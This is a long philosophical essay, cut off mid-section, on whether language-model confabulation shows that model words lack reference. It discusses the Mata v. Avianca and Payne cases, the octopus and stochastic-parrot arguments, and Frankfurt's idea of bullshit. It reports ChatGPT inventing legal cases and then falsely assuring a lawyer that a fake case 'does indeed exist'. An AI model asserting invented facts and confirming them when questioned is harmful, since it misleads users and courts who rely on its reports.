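# Does confabulation show that language models' words lack reference?

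## What is confabulation, and what is a deflationary account?

Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text and can then generate new text. Their output is usually fluent and often correct, but they occasionally produce fluent, specific and false statements in the same tone as everything else, such as a made-up date of birth, quotation, or journal article with authors and page numbers. Confabulation is one name for this. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about its cause. Deflationary accounts, one family of explanations, hold that a language model has only ever dealt with text, that its words have no connection to things, and that we should therefore expect it to fabricate.

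The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York court. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an alleged knee injury on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents to the contrary. He first asked for an argument and got general remarks about the law. He then typed "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated cases that did not exist. In June 2023 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 for submitting the fake decisions and then standing by them.

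One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had a docket number, a Federal Reporter citation and a panel of three appeals judges. The docket number belongs to a different case, and the citation to another. The three judges are real, but one sits on a different court. The opinion cited other decisions, several of which also don't exist. Others are real but irrelevant to the point they were cited for. One, cited as authority on bankruptcy, is about sanctions for attorney misconduct. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". When Schwartz asked whether Varghese was a real case, the reply was that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw, a legal database.

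Three years later, the same problem arose in a murder case. Hannah Payne had asked for a new trial, and the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI software to draft her briefs and the trial court's order denying the request. The Supreme Court of Georgia found nine citations in that order that either did not exist or did not support the point at issue. On 5 May 2026, in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (FindLaw), it threw out the order and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months.

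Such filings are no longer rare. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a running database of court decisions kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and the vendor Vaquill reported a count of 2,184 from the same database in October. Fabricated citations also appear in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against bibliographic databases. Some real references fail to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the study took the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. It estimated 146,932 non-existent citations in four archives for 2025. That figure includes an extrapolation for the last months of the year, but it is probably low because a real title with an invented volume number passes the check. In biomedicine,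 about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026, according to a Lancet study summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

### How a model comes to produce text

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed it an enormous body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really did come next gets a little more. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of these steps:

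P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, a language model fits a probability distribution to the text it has seen, which statisticians call density estimation (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Nothing in this process labels sentences as true or false. A true sentence gains probability only by resembling the text, which works very well for well-known facts. As an example of the scale, Olmo 3, whose developers released all of its data and intermediate versions, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

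The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Olmo 3's reasoning version first learned to imitate worked examples of good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems and received a reward when a checker found the answer right. Other developers vary these steps. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models stage by stage, including one that goes through reinforcement learning before the training on pairs and one that skips the imitation step. The line between base training and post-training is also no longer sharp, because Olmo 3's developers had already mixed instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of base training.

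An argument that relies on models learning only to predict text fits a base model best. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics or code is a different kind of training, which raises the question of whether it changes what the model's words mean.

Once training ends, the model generates text by sampling. It computes probabilities for the next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Three candidates at 60, 30 and 10 per cent keep those probabilities at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 100 per cent, however low it was at T = 1. The text doesn't show these probabilities, so a reader can't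 tell a date that had a probability of three per cent from one that had 99.

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. It answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January. The correct date is in the autumn. Draws from a nearly flat distribution would vary in about this way. Errors can also arise at other points, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists rare facts in pretraining, rewards for guessing in post-training, and ambiguous prompts and sampling choices at inference.

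### Three kinds of error

A model can contradict its own prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the original article says the regulator approved it in 2019. Kalai and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, it answered two or three in all ten trials.

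A model can also contradict facts about the world, as with the birthday, or invent something outright. The taxonomy's example of invention is the "Parisian Tiger", supposedly hunted to extinction in 1885.

Researchers usually call errors that contradict the prompt intrinsic and the others extrinsic, but the meanings of these terms have shifted. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the choice of definition determines what a test measures. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, distinguishes hallucination from factual error, because a model that repeats a popular misconception is wrong about the world but faithful to the text it learned from.

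Confabulation is fluent, specific and false output produced as if it were known. It includes invented items and specific falsehoods about the world. It excludes contradictions of the prompt, because the right answer was in the input and the model misread it rather than filling a gap. Repeated misconceptions are a borderline case because they meet the definition, but the model copied them rather than making them up.

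The court filings contain both central kinds of confabulation. Charlotin sorts the errors in the Mata case into ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. These answers could be mistakes about a real dissertation or, because the titles are made up, descriptions of nothing. Much of the argument about reference depends on how such cases are classified.

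### The quarrel over the word

"Hallucination" is the usual term. It began as a neutral term in computer vision for adding plausible detail to an image, such as one of a blurred face. By 2015, according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy was using it for an incorrect citation link that a small text model had generated. To hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, so the word implies a system that normally tracks the facts but sometimes fails. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject that implication in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Macbeth's eyesight normally connects him to the world and fails when he sees the dagger, but a chatbot, they argue, never had that connection. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*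 makes the more practical objection that the label lumps together problems with different causes, including unclear prompts, missing sources and tampered training data.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. On this account, the cause is what developers build the system to do, which is to produce humanlike text. Truth is not part of that aim, so the output is bullshit even when it happens to be right. Schwartz had independently reached much the same diagnosis when he told the court that ChatGPT had been responding "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing".

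The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie proposed the term "undesirable output" in June 2026. They had already argued in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, that humanlike wording encourages misplaced trust and obscures the developers' role. Furze explains the reasoning behind the new term in *What are AI hallucinations?* The system does the same thing whether the result is true or made up, and the difference exists only for the reader. The term therefore deliberately names no special cause. It also covers insults, dull poems and unwanted recipes, so it is too broad to be useful for studying fabrication in particular.

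Furze concludes that no quantity of better sources changes what the process fundamentally is. That may be true, but a meteorologist's good and bad forecasts also come from a single method. That method can still be more or less accurate, and the forecasts are still about the weather.

"Confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes patients who give false accounts without meaning to deceive. *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025), a post on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's blog Skywritings, defends applying the word to models. The post is a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude, which generated much of the text. Claude's output gives the textbook explanation, in which a damaged memory leaves gaps and the patient fills them. Harnad dismisses this and points to Capgras syndrome, in which someone insists that a familiar person is an impostor. In Capgras syndrome,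 memory is intact, and the story makes sense of a strange experience. He also concedes that patients feel something while models, in his view, do not, and that nobody knows the mechanism in patients.

The lack of an agreed mechanism is an advantage, because the word then doesn't presuppose one. Applied to models, "confabulation" can describe the output while leaving open whether the cause is missing information, indifference to truth or a lack of reference. The word also doesn't imply that models understand, and Harnad himself calls them "ungrounded".

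### A note on the fridge

Suppose someone leaves a note on the fridge that reads "The milk is off." The note's *form* is the visible ink marks and their order. *Reference* is the relation between "the milk" and one particular carton. The writer's words also have *grounding*, meaning they are linked to the milk by more than other words, because the writer opened the carton and smelled it. The writer also has a *communicative intent*, something to get across, which here is a warning not to use the milk. A flatmate who reads no English could copy the note perfectly but would have only its form.

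The note can go wrong in two ways. If the milk is fine, the note is false but still about that carton. If there is no milk in the fridge, "the milk" refers to nothing. Confabulations seem to include both kinds of error. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" names no case, while placing Judge Patrick Higginbotham on the Eleventh Circuit looks like a false claim about a real man. The two camps dispute whether the model's words refer to him or only the reader's do.

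### Deflationary and inflationary accounts

A deflationary account explains a model's behaviour without crediting it with understanding, belief or reference. Its best-known statements are a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, which features an eavesdropping octopus, and the "stochastic parrots" paper of the following year. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2024) recalls writing the octopus paper in reaction to widespread claims that language models understand language, and describes the models as systems that output plausible sequences of words. On this account, a model has no perception of the world and nothing to communicate. It receives only the form of language, which is enough to make its output fluent but not to make it true, because truth requires some contact with what the words are about. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by the US privacy organisation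 EPIC, concludes that hallucinations are therefore "an inevitability". The account is simple, since it posits nothing beyond what the engineers put in, and it explains why a fake precedent reads as smoothly as a real one.

An inflationary account credits the model with at least some of these things. Someone can hold that a model's words refer and still deny that it believes or feels anything. One reason for the view is that people wrote the training text about the world, and predicting that text well may require learning a good deal about the world. Another comes from externalism about reference, the thesis that what a word refers to depends partly on its history of use and not only on what is in the speaker's head. People who have never been near Bangkok can refer to it because they took the name over from others, and perhaps a model does the same. Word-by-word production doesn't prove much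 against the view, since human speakers also produce one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues remark. They also cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is accurate. On this view, a confabulation is a mistake with ordinary causes, such as missing information and tests that reward guessing.

The missing-reference argument uses the deflationary view to explain confabulations like those in the court filings. It holds that models confabulate because training on form gives their words no reference or grounding. People also argue in the other direction, taking each fabricated citation as a sign that the words never referred to anything. This raises two questions. The first is whether the argument is sound, which depends on whether training on form really leaves words without reference and whether missing reference would produce confabulation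 if it did. The second is what the argument predicts about which things a model will get wrong, and when, that an explanation from missing information does not.

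## How is fabrication supposed to follow from learning form alone?

The missing-reference argument combines two claims from different papers. The first, that training on form cannot teach a system what words mean, comes from a 2020 paper that has little to do with false output. The second, that such a system will therefore make things up, appeared in a 2022 paper about search engines. The second claim has little support, which is easy to miss when the two are presented as one argument.

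### Meaning as a set of pairs

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) criticized colleagues who described models such as BERT and GPT-2 as understanding language. They claim a priori that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. This is supposed to follow from what the training data contain, and so to hold however big or clever the model is.

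They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M is a set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it. For the note on the fridge, e is the sentence "The milk is off" and i is the warning. Intents always concern something outside language, though it can be as abstract as a bank balance or an imagined world.

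The same sentence could also be a complaint to whoever did the shopping. The conventional or standing meaning stays constant across such uses. Bender and Koller represent it with a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning s. They take no side on what standing meanings are, but they require them to connect to something beyond language, for instance through a way of testing them for truth against a model of the world. A speaker starts with an intent and picks an expression whose standing meaning suits it. The listener recovers the standing meaning, then works out the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker. The intent can go well beyond the standing meaning. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to put a hand inside their coat, which nobody would learn from the standing meaning of "Napoleon".

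A body of text contains expressions but not the things that M and C pair them with. Learning either relation from text alone would be like learning who lives where from a list of residents without addresses. A longer list wouldn't help, so Bender and Koller are not persuaded by the reply that models see an enormous amount of text.

Bender and Koller draw on two older arguments. The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book, and Harnad (1990) observed that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Searle allowed that the man's answers might be perfect, but Bender and Koller make the riskier claim that a system trained only on form would eventually give answers that reveal its lack of understanding.

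### The octopus

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and never sees the islands, but he is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

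At first the conversation is about daily life, and O may well go undetected. Small talk mostly serves to keep people company, so a reply only has to fit what came before. This stage is a concession that learning form alone can produce convincing conversation.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks B how it works and how to improve it. O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he couldn't build one even if he had the materials. But he has noticed that these words turn up in the same sort of messages as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered those with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may be quite happy with it. This stage is meant to show that A supplies the reply's meaning herself, because she assumes that it comes from someone who means something.

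Finally a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. A stock reply won't do, because the answer depends on what sticks and bears are like. O can't give a useful answer, and A would notice this if she survived long enough. Bender and Koller argue more generally that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply.

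The bear example proves less than it seems to. Many fluent English speakers have no useful advice about bears either, so the test confuses knowing what words refer to with knowing what to do. The story also wasn't meant as proof. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed, points out that Bender and Koller infer O's failure from his lack of meaning, not the other way round. In a conference chat quoted in the essay, Bender wrote that the story was meant to show what is missing from O's input, whether or not he could fool A. Koller was more willing to make a prediction, and agreed in the same chat that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that knows only form.

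Two smaller thought experiments show more clearly what input is missing. In one, a model trains on all the valid Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and must then run a program. In the other, it trains on English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing linking the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and count that in the tests' favour, because the training data plainly lack what the tasks need.

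The Java case also shows how hard it is to find data that are only form. GitHub is full of unit tests, which are short pieces of code that specify what output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, and they count this as partial grounding. This distinction is odd, because a unit test is text like the rest of the code. They also exempt systems trained on more than string prediction, such as reading-comprehension questions with marked answers. Post-training that rewards correct answers seems to be exempt too, so it remains open whether a chatbot has learned some meaning.

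### The parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* mainly about the risks of ever larger models, such as energy use and biased, undocumented training data, but the title comes from a short passage on language. They argue that generated text has no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. People who write for strangers still imagine who will read them and what they have in common. A language model cannot have learned to do this, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Readers don't notice the absence because they cannot help reading intent into fluent prose. The model only stitches together forms it has seen, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

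The point about missing intent repeats the octopus argument, but the claims that a language model has no model of the world or of the reader are additions, and researchers can test them by looking for such representations inside the model. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports doing this in six models from four families, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information off a model's internal activity. The probes recovered what the sender of a message was trying to do, even when the message left this unstated, and the ability came from pretraining. A probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and the replies suggest that it often goes unused. When senders wanted recognition and not feedback, the default replies respected this only about 65 per cent of the time. Still, the probe results cast doubt on the claim that there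 is no model of the reader, and on the reason given for it.

Bender and colleagues discuss truth in the parrot paper mostly in terms of accountability. They worry that synthetic text enters conversations without any person or organisation being accountable for it, including for whether it is true. That is a fair worry about institutions, but a newspaper could take full responsibility for an automated weather report without changing what the report's words refer to.

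"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reprints a passage in which GPT-3, asked who leads the Wagner mercenary group, produced a biography of Dmitry Utkin with a year of birth, a seat in the Russian parliament since 2016 and a list of military commands. The biography looks very much like a confabulation. The paper uses it to illustrate how coherent generated text can seem and does not discuss whether the details are right, which in hindsight seems a missed opportunity.

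### Making stuff up

The explicit link to fabrication came out of a dispute about search engines. In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google had proposed systems that would answer questions directly, as an expert would, instead of pointing to documents. They admitted that existing language models had no true understanding of the world and were prone to hallucinating, but they listed these as separate defects.

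In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) blame the habit of "making stuff up" on how language models work, since nobody built them to put a stored body of information into words and they are "only manipulating the form of language". They support this with the octopus paper's principle that a system cannot learn what is not in its data.

That sentence contains two explanations, that the model manipulates only form and that it has no underlying information to express. A railway station's announcement system also manipulates form. It strings together recorded phrases, and nothing in it connects the word "Leeds" to the city. But its designers built it to express what is in the timetable database, so it doesn't announce trains that don't exist. If a language model invents cases because it has no such database behind it, the lack of reference may have nothing to do with the inventions.

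In a footnote, Shah and Bender go further and deny that models make things up at all. They say that models generate plausible strings, and that any meaning these have comes from the reader. This is consistent with the octopus thought experiment, but it makes confabulation harder to explain. If the string "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" meant nothing until Schwartz read it, the same is true of every real case name that ChatGPT has produced. Since true and false output both lack meaning until someone reads them, that lack can't explain why some output is false.

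### The argument in steps

None of these papers lays out the whole argument. Put together from all of them, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Training gives a language model only the form of language.
2. Form alone carries too little signal for a learner to work out what the forms are about.
3. So the model has no mapping from its words to the world.
4. A system with no such mapping cannot tell a true sentence from a merely plausible one, and so has no means of aiming at truth. (This is the bridging premise.)
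5. So the model can only produce what is plausible, given the patterns in its text.
6. Where those patterns are rich, plausible sentences are mostly true. Where the patterns run out, plausible sentences are often false.
7. So the model will produce fluent falsehoods where the patterns run out.

The last three steps could hold without the first four. Anyone who thinks that confabulation comes from missing information can agree that a base model produces plausible text because its developers trained it to, and that plausible text goes wrong where information is scarce. Fabrication follows from these two claims, neither of which mentions reference. The deflationary account adds the word "only" in step 5. It holds that a system without reference could never produce more than plausible text, however its developers trained it, and the bridging premise has to establish this.

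### Does text really leave meaning open?

Critics of the octopus argument usually attack the premise that form carries too little signal. People write about a world they share, so the relations between words tend to copy the relations between things. Imagine a radio that picks up nothing but talk shows and has a camera with a single pixel. From the talk it learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts and that "yellow" and "turquoise" differ more. From the camera it learns which colours resemble each other. It now has two maps, one of colour words and one of colours. If they have the same shape, and the shape is irregular enough to fit only one way round, the radio can lay one over the other and match "yellow" to yellow, though nobody ever pointed at anything. (With colours spaced evenly over a sphere there would be many ways to fit the maps together, and the trick would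 fail.)

Real models partly support this. BERT-Large learned from books and Wikipedia, and the vision model ResNet152 learned from photographs. A linear map, fitted on a few matching pairs of image and word, takes the vision model's representation of a new image close to the right word. In about two thirds of cases, the right word is among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates. Larger language models fit better. This is good evidence that the two models' representations have similar structures. But narrowing the candidates to 100 words is still far from picking out a referent, and fitting the map required matching pairs, which O never had.

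Some machine translation systems learn from separate texts in each language, with no translated pairs to start from, by aligning the structure of one language with that of the other. Bender and Koller concede that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Since that reply is always available, it is hard to see what result could count against them.

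In a more recent reply, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that statistical patterns in text mirror the structure of the world but deny that this amounts to reference. People put that structure into text through perception, action and argument with one another, and a model trained on the text inherits it without having such contact with the world. On this view, the model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris is the capital of France. Externalists would answer that most speakers come to refer with a word by inheriting it from others. Even if the reply succeeds, its concession weakens the missing-reference argument. If text mirrors the world well, a model without reference can still use the patterns in text to favour true sentences over merely plausible ones.

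The newest support for the deflationary side is mathematical. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how well any listener could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. They measure the uncertainty that remains as entropy, written H, and split it in two:

H(meaning | words) = H(meaning | words, context) + I(meaning; context | words)

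The first term on the right is the ambiguity left over when the listener knows both the words and the situation, and they take it to be small. The second is what only the situation can settle. If there are k possible meanings and p is the probability of recovering the right one, then

p ≤ 1 − (H(meaning | words) − H₂(p)) / log(k − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The more the words leave open, the lower the ceiling, and no quantity of training text can raise it.

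They tested this on Mandarin, in which speakers often drop a pronoun that the situation makes obvious. The task was to recover the intended pronoun from about 905,000 lines of television subtitles. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was about 93 per cent. A crude rule that uses the pronoun if one is present and otherwise guesses "I" got 85 per cent, and models of up to 14 billion parameters did little better.

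The theorem is sound, but it supports the missing-reference argument less than the paper's title suggests. It applies to every listener, including a native speaker who reads one of those subtitles without context, and nobody would conclude from this limit that the native speaker's words lack reference. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a chatbot normally receives that in its prompt. Most importantly, the theorem concerns what a speaker intended, and someone can be certain what a sentence means without knowing whether it is true.

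### From no reference to no truth

Even if learning from form alone leaves words without reference, it takes a further argument to show that a system trained this way will fabricate, and Bender and Koller don't supply one. The octopus in their thought experiment doesn't confabulate. His worst reply about the catapult is vague praise, with no invented details such as a docket number and three named judges. They also warn readers not to confuse communicative intent with the truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or can lie. On their definitions, a system could recover every intent and still output falsehoods, so a system's inability to recover intents doesn't settle how often its output will be false.

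Bender and Koller come closest to an explanation in an appendix of samples from GPT-2. Given the start of a story about a man with some sticks being chased by a bear, GPT-2 generated advice to punch the bear and run to the store. Given "Three plus five equals", it continued with seven, six, ten and five in different samples, and once with no number. Bender and Koller suggest that the bear advice is useless because GPT-2 does not know what the sentences mean, and they say that no pure language model can do such sums. They do not consider other causes, such as the model's size. *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the arithmetic soon afterwards on GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, and it answered correctly.

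Their definitions suggest a better argument. Standing meanings are what people test for truth. A system without them has nothing to test, so it cannot know what would make "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines is a real case" true. That seems right, but a librarian who reads no Georgian could still sort Georgian citations into real and invented by matching them letter by letter against a catalogue. The librarian could do this very accurately without learning what a single title means.

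The bridging premise is therefore ambiguous. "Cannot tell true from plausible" may mean that the system cannot grasp what the difference is. Lack of reference might well have that result, but the librarian cannot grasp the difference either and still sorts the citations correctly. The premise may instead mean that the system cannot reliably produce the true ones. That inability would lead to fabrication, but it doesn't follow from lack of reference, because it depends on what information the system has and what its training rewards. For citations, the standard example of confabulation, much of the relevant information is itself text.

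Likely words and true ones can also differ for reasons unrelated to reference. *To Dissect an Octopus* gives the example of reporting bias, in which people mention black sheep more readily than white ones because white sheep are not worth mentioning. Similarly, "pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". In a test by the linguist Allyson Ettinger, BERT's top suggestions for completing "A robin is not a ..." were "robin" and "bird". A model could encode the facts about robins perfectly and still rank those words first, because its training rewarded the likely word rather than the true one.

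Two recent papers assert outright that fabrication follows from learning form alone. Floridi and colleagues hold that hallucinations are "intrinsic to this architecture". For a person with a question, h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that the person could draw from consulting reliable written sources, and let P_AI(h) be the set that a reader would take from the model's answer. In their definition, the model hallucinates when P_AI(h) is not a subset of P_human(h). If a model is asked what photosynthesis needs and answers "light and carbon dioxide", it does not hallucinate, although it leaves out water, but if it answers "light, carbon dioxide and soil", it does, because the person could not draw the claim about soil from reliable sources.

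The definition is clear, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because it compares a model's output with what the sources support and leaves out the world. Floridi and colleagues do include an arrow for human experience of the world, which models are supposed to lack, but they state that it "does not intervene" in their analysis of hallucinations. A falsehood found in the sources therefore doesn't count as a hallucination, but some true statements do, because the sources don't support them. For example, Floridi and colleagues class it as a failure when a shopping company's support chatbot gives correct help with Python code, since nothing in the company's documents backs it up.

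Refusals cause more trouble for the argument. A model that declines to answer asserts nothing, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so a refusal never counts as a hallucination. A model with no grounding could therefore avoid hallucination completely by declining whenever its sources don't supply an answer. Such a model might be difficult to build, but not because it lacks grounding. The paper's own list of where things go wrong includes distortion when text becomes tokens, biased datasets, faulty generalisation, ambiguous prompts, unlucky sampling and misreading by the user, but not missing reference. Floridi and colleagues have shown that many different failures fit one formula, which is useful for classifying them but doesn't show that they have one cause, let alone an incurable one.

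Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, attributes fabrication to a lack of common ground, the stock of facts that people in a conversation share and know they share. It might include the fact that there is a fire, that Fred is the only person "he" could refer to, and that Leibniz died in the eighteenth century. In a factual conversation, it also includes the expectation that everyone will tell the truth. Worden argues that language models have no common ground because they have no facts, "only patterns of words". On this account, they hallucinate because they have no way to recognize that a discussion is factual and no world model for determining what is true.

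The claim that models have only patterns of words is the point in dispute, and Worden mostly asserts it. If those patterns reliably yield the right century for Leibniz but not the right birthday for an obscure computer scientist, something has to explain the difference. A lack of common ground can't explain it, because common ground is missing from every conversation. Worden's most testable example is chess. He claims that a language model can recite the rules but can't finish a game without breaking them, because it lacks the shared understanding that a game is going on. This was out of date when he wrote it, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was already finishing most of its games without an illegal move in 2023. Even when a model makes illegal moves, a simpler explanation is that it has lost track of the board.

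The expectation of truthfulness is a more interesting suggestion. The prompt that led DeepSeek-V3 to give three wrong birthdays did ask for an answer only if the model knew it. Worden could reply that a sentence in a prompt is not yet a shared expectation, and that may be right. But a liar ignores the expectation of truthfulness and still refers to things, and the station's announcement system gives true departure times without having any expectations. So whether a system's words refer is a separate question from whether anything steers it towards the truth.

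## What does the "bullshit" account add?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater deal with falsehood more directly than the octopus and parrot papers do. Their case for the word "bullshit", made in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2024, differs from the octopus argument, though the two are easy to confuse. The octopus argument is about what a model's words pick out, while theirs is about what guides the model's output, and a speaker can fail in either respect without failing in the other.

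### Liars and bullshitters

Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* distinguishes bullshitters from liars by their attitudes to the truth. Suppose a used-car dealer knows that a gearbox is failing and tells the buyer it is sound. To tell this lie, the dealer has to keep track of the gearbox's condition. A second dealer has never looked at the gearbox and calls it sound because that helps the sale. The second dealer is bullshitting, even if the gearbox turns out to be fine. Both dealers pretend to report the facts, but the first wants to hide them and the second doesn't care what they are. Frankfurt thought the second attitude more dangerous, because a liar still recognises the authority of the truth by working against it.

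Frankfurt's account contains two conditions that don't always go together. The negative one is that the speaker is indifferent to how things really are. The positive one is that the speaker must be trying to deceive people about what he is doing. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints the passage where Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter might not deceive anyone about the facts, and that his only indispensable mark is that he "misrepresents what he is up to".

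Hicks, Humphries and Slater point out that some of Frankfurt's own examples seem to meet only the negative condition. Fania Pascal, who was unwell, told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She presumably had no idea how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to mislead him about her expertise. Marlboro's advertisers associated smokers with brave cowboys, but they probably weren't pretending to believe it. Other readers treat deception as central, including Reitsma in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (2025). The choice matters a great deal for a language model, because trying to deceive takes an intention and being indifferent perhaps does not. It rarely matters much for people, since someone who doesn't care about the truth usually hides the fact.

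### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish two kinds of bullshit, which they define in general as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Bullshit is *hard* if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and *soft* otherwise. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and they argue for this by cases.

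Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its output, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they reflect what its developers designed it to do, which is to produce text that people can't tell from human writing, not to convey truths. They allow that ChatGPT may be more likely to produce true sentences than false ones, since people are right more often than chance. But human bullshitters also get things right, and some truth makes bullshit more convincing.

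The weak step is inferring that something with no intention to tell the truth is indifferent to it. Someone who has never heard of a football match doesn't intend to follow the score, but we wouldn't normally call that person indifferent to the result. Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge the problem, writing that a rock can't care about anything either and that it would be "patently absurd" to conclude that rocks are bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text, appears to perform speech acts independently of its users, and has a design that makes bullshit effective.

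This excludes rocks, but the first half of the argument still applies to a speaking clock. The clock has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths, and it produces sentences that look like statements of fact. It would then be a soft bullshitter, although it is almost never wrong. A good reply is that its makers built it to be accurate, but then the argument depends entirely on the clock's design and not on its lack of intentions. Whether ChatGPT is indifferent to truth would likewise depend on what its developers select for. "Humanlike text" is a fair description of the target in pretraining, but a worse description of the target in the last stage of Olmo 3's training, which rewarded the model when a checker found its answer right.

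Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, takes the same step quickly. He writes that a model naming the capital of Canada doesn't care whether the answer is right, because "There's nothing there to do the caring," and concludes that it is bullshitting. But his essay also contains a useful test that supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a friend who wants to pass for an insomniac says he slept three hours. If he always understates how much he has slept, you can infer that he slept longer. If he is making up a low number, you can infer nothing, because bullshit has no connection to the facts. A chatbot's answer about the capital of Canada is very good evidence of what the capital is, so by Landes's test it isn't bullshit.

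### Does a bullshitter need a mind?

A blunter objection is that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an essay on a Springer Nature community site, argues that a bullshitter adopts a posture towards the truth and a program that computes likely next words does not, so attributing indifference to the program is a "category mistake". Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipated this objection and offer two replies.

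The first is that ChatGPT's creators and users are agents even if ChatGPT is not. A person who uses it to write an essay doesn't care whether the essay is true and wants the reader to believe it. On Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman similarly calls the output of such systems "bullshit by proxy". This fits a student who hands in a generated essay much better than it fits Schwartz, the lawyer in the Avianca case. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and someone indifferent to the answer would not have bothered to ask.

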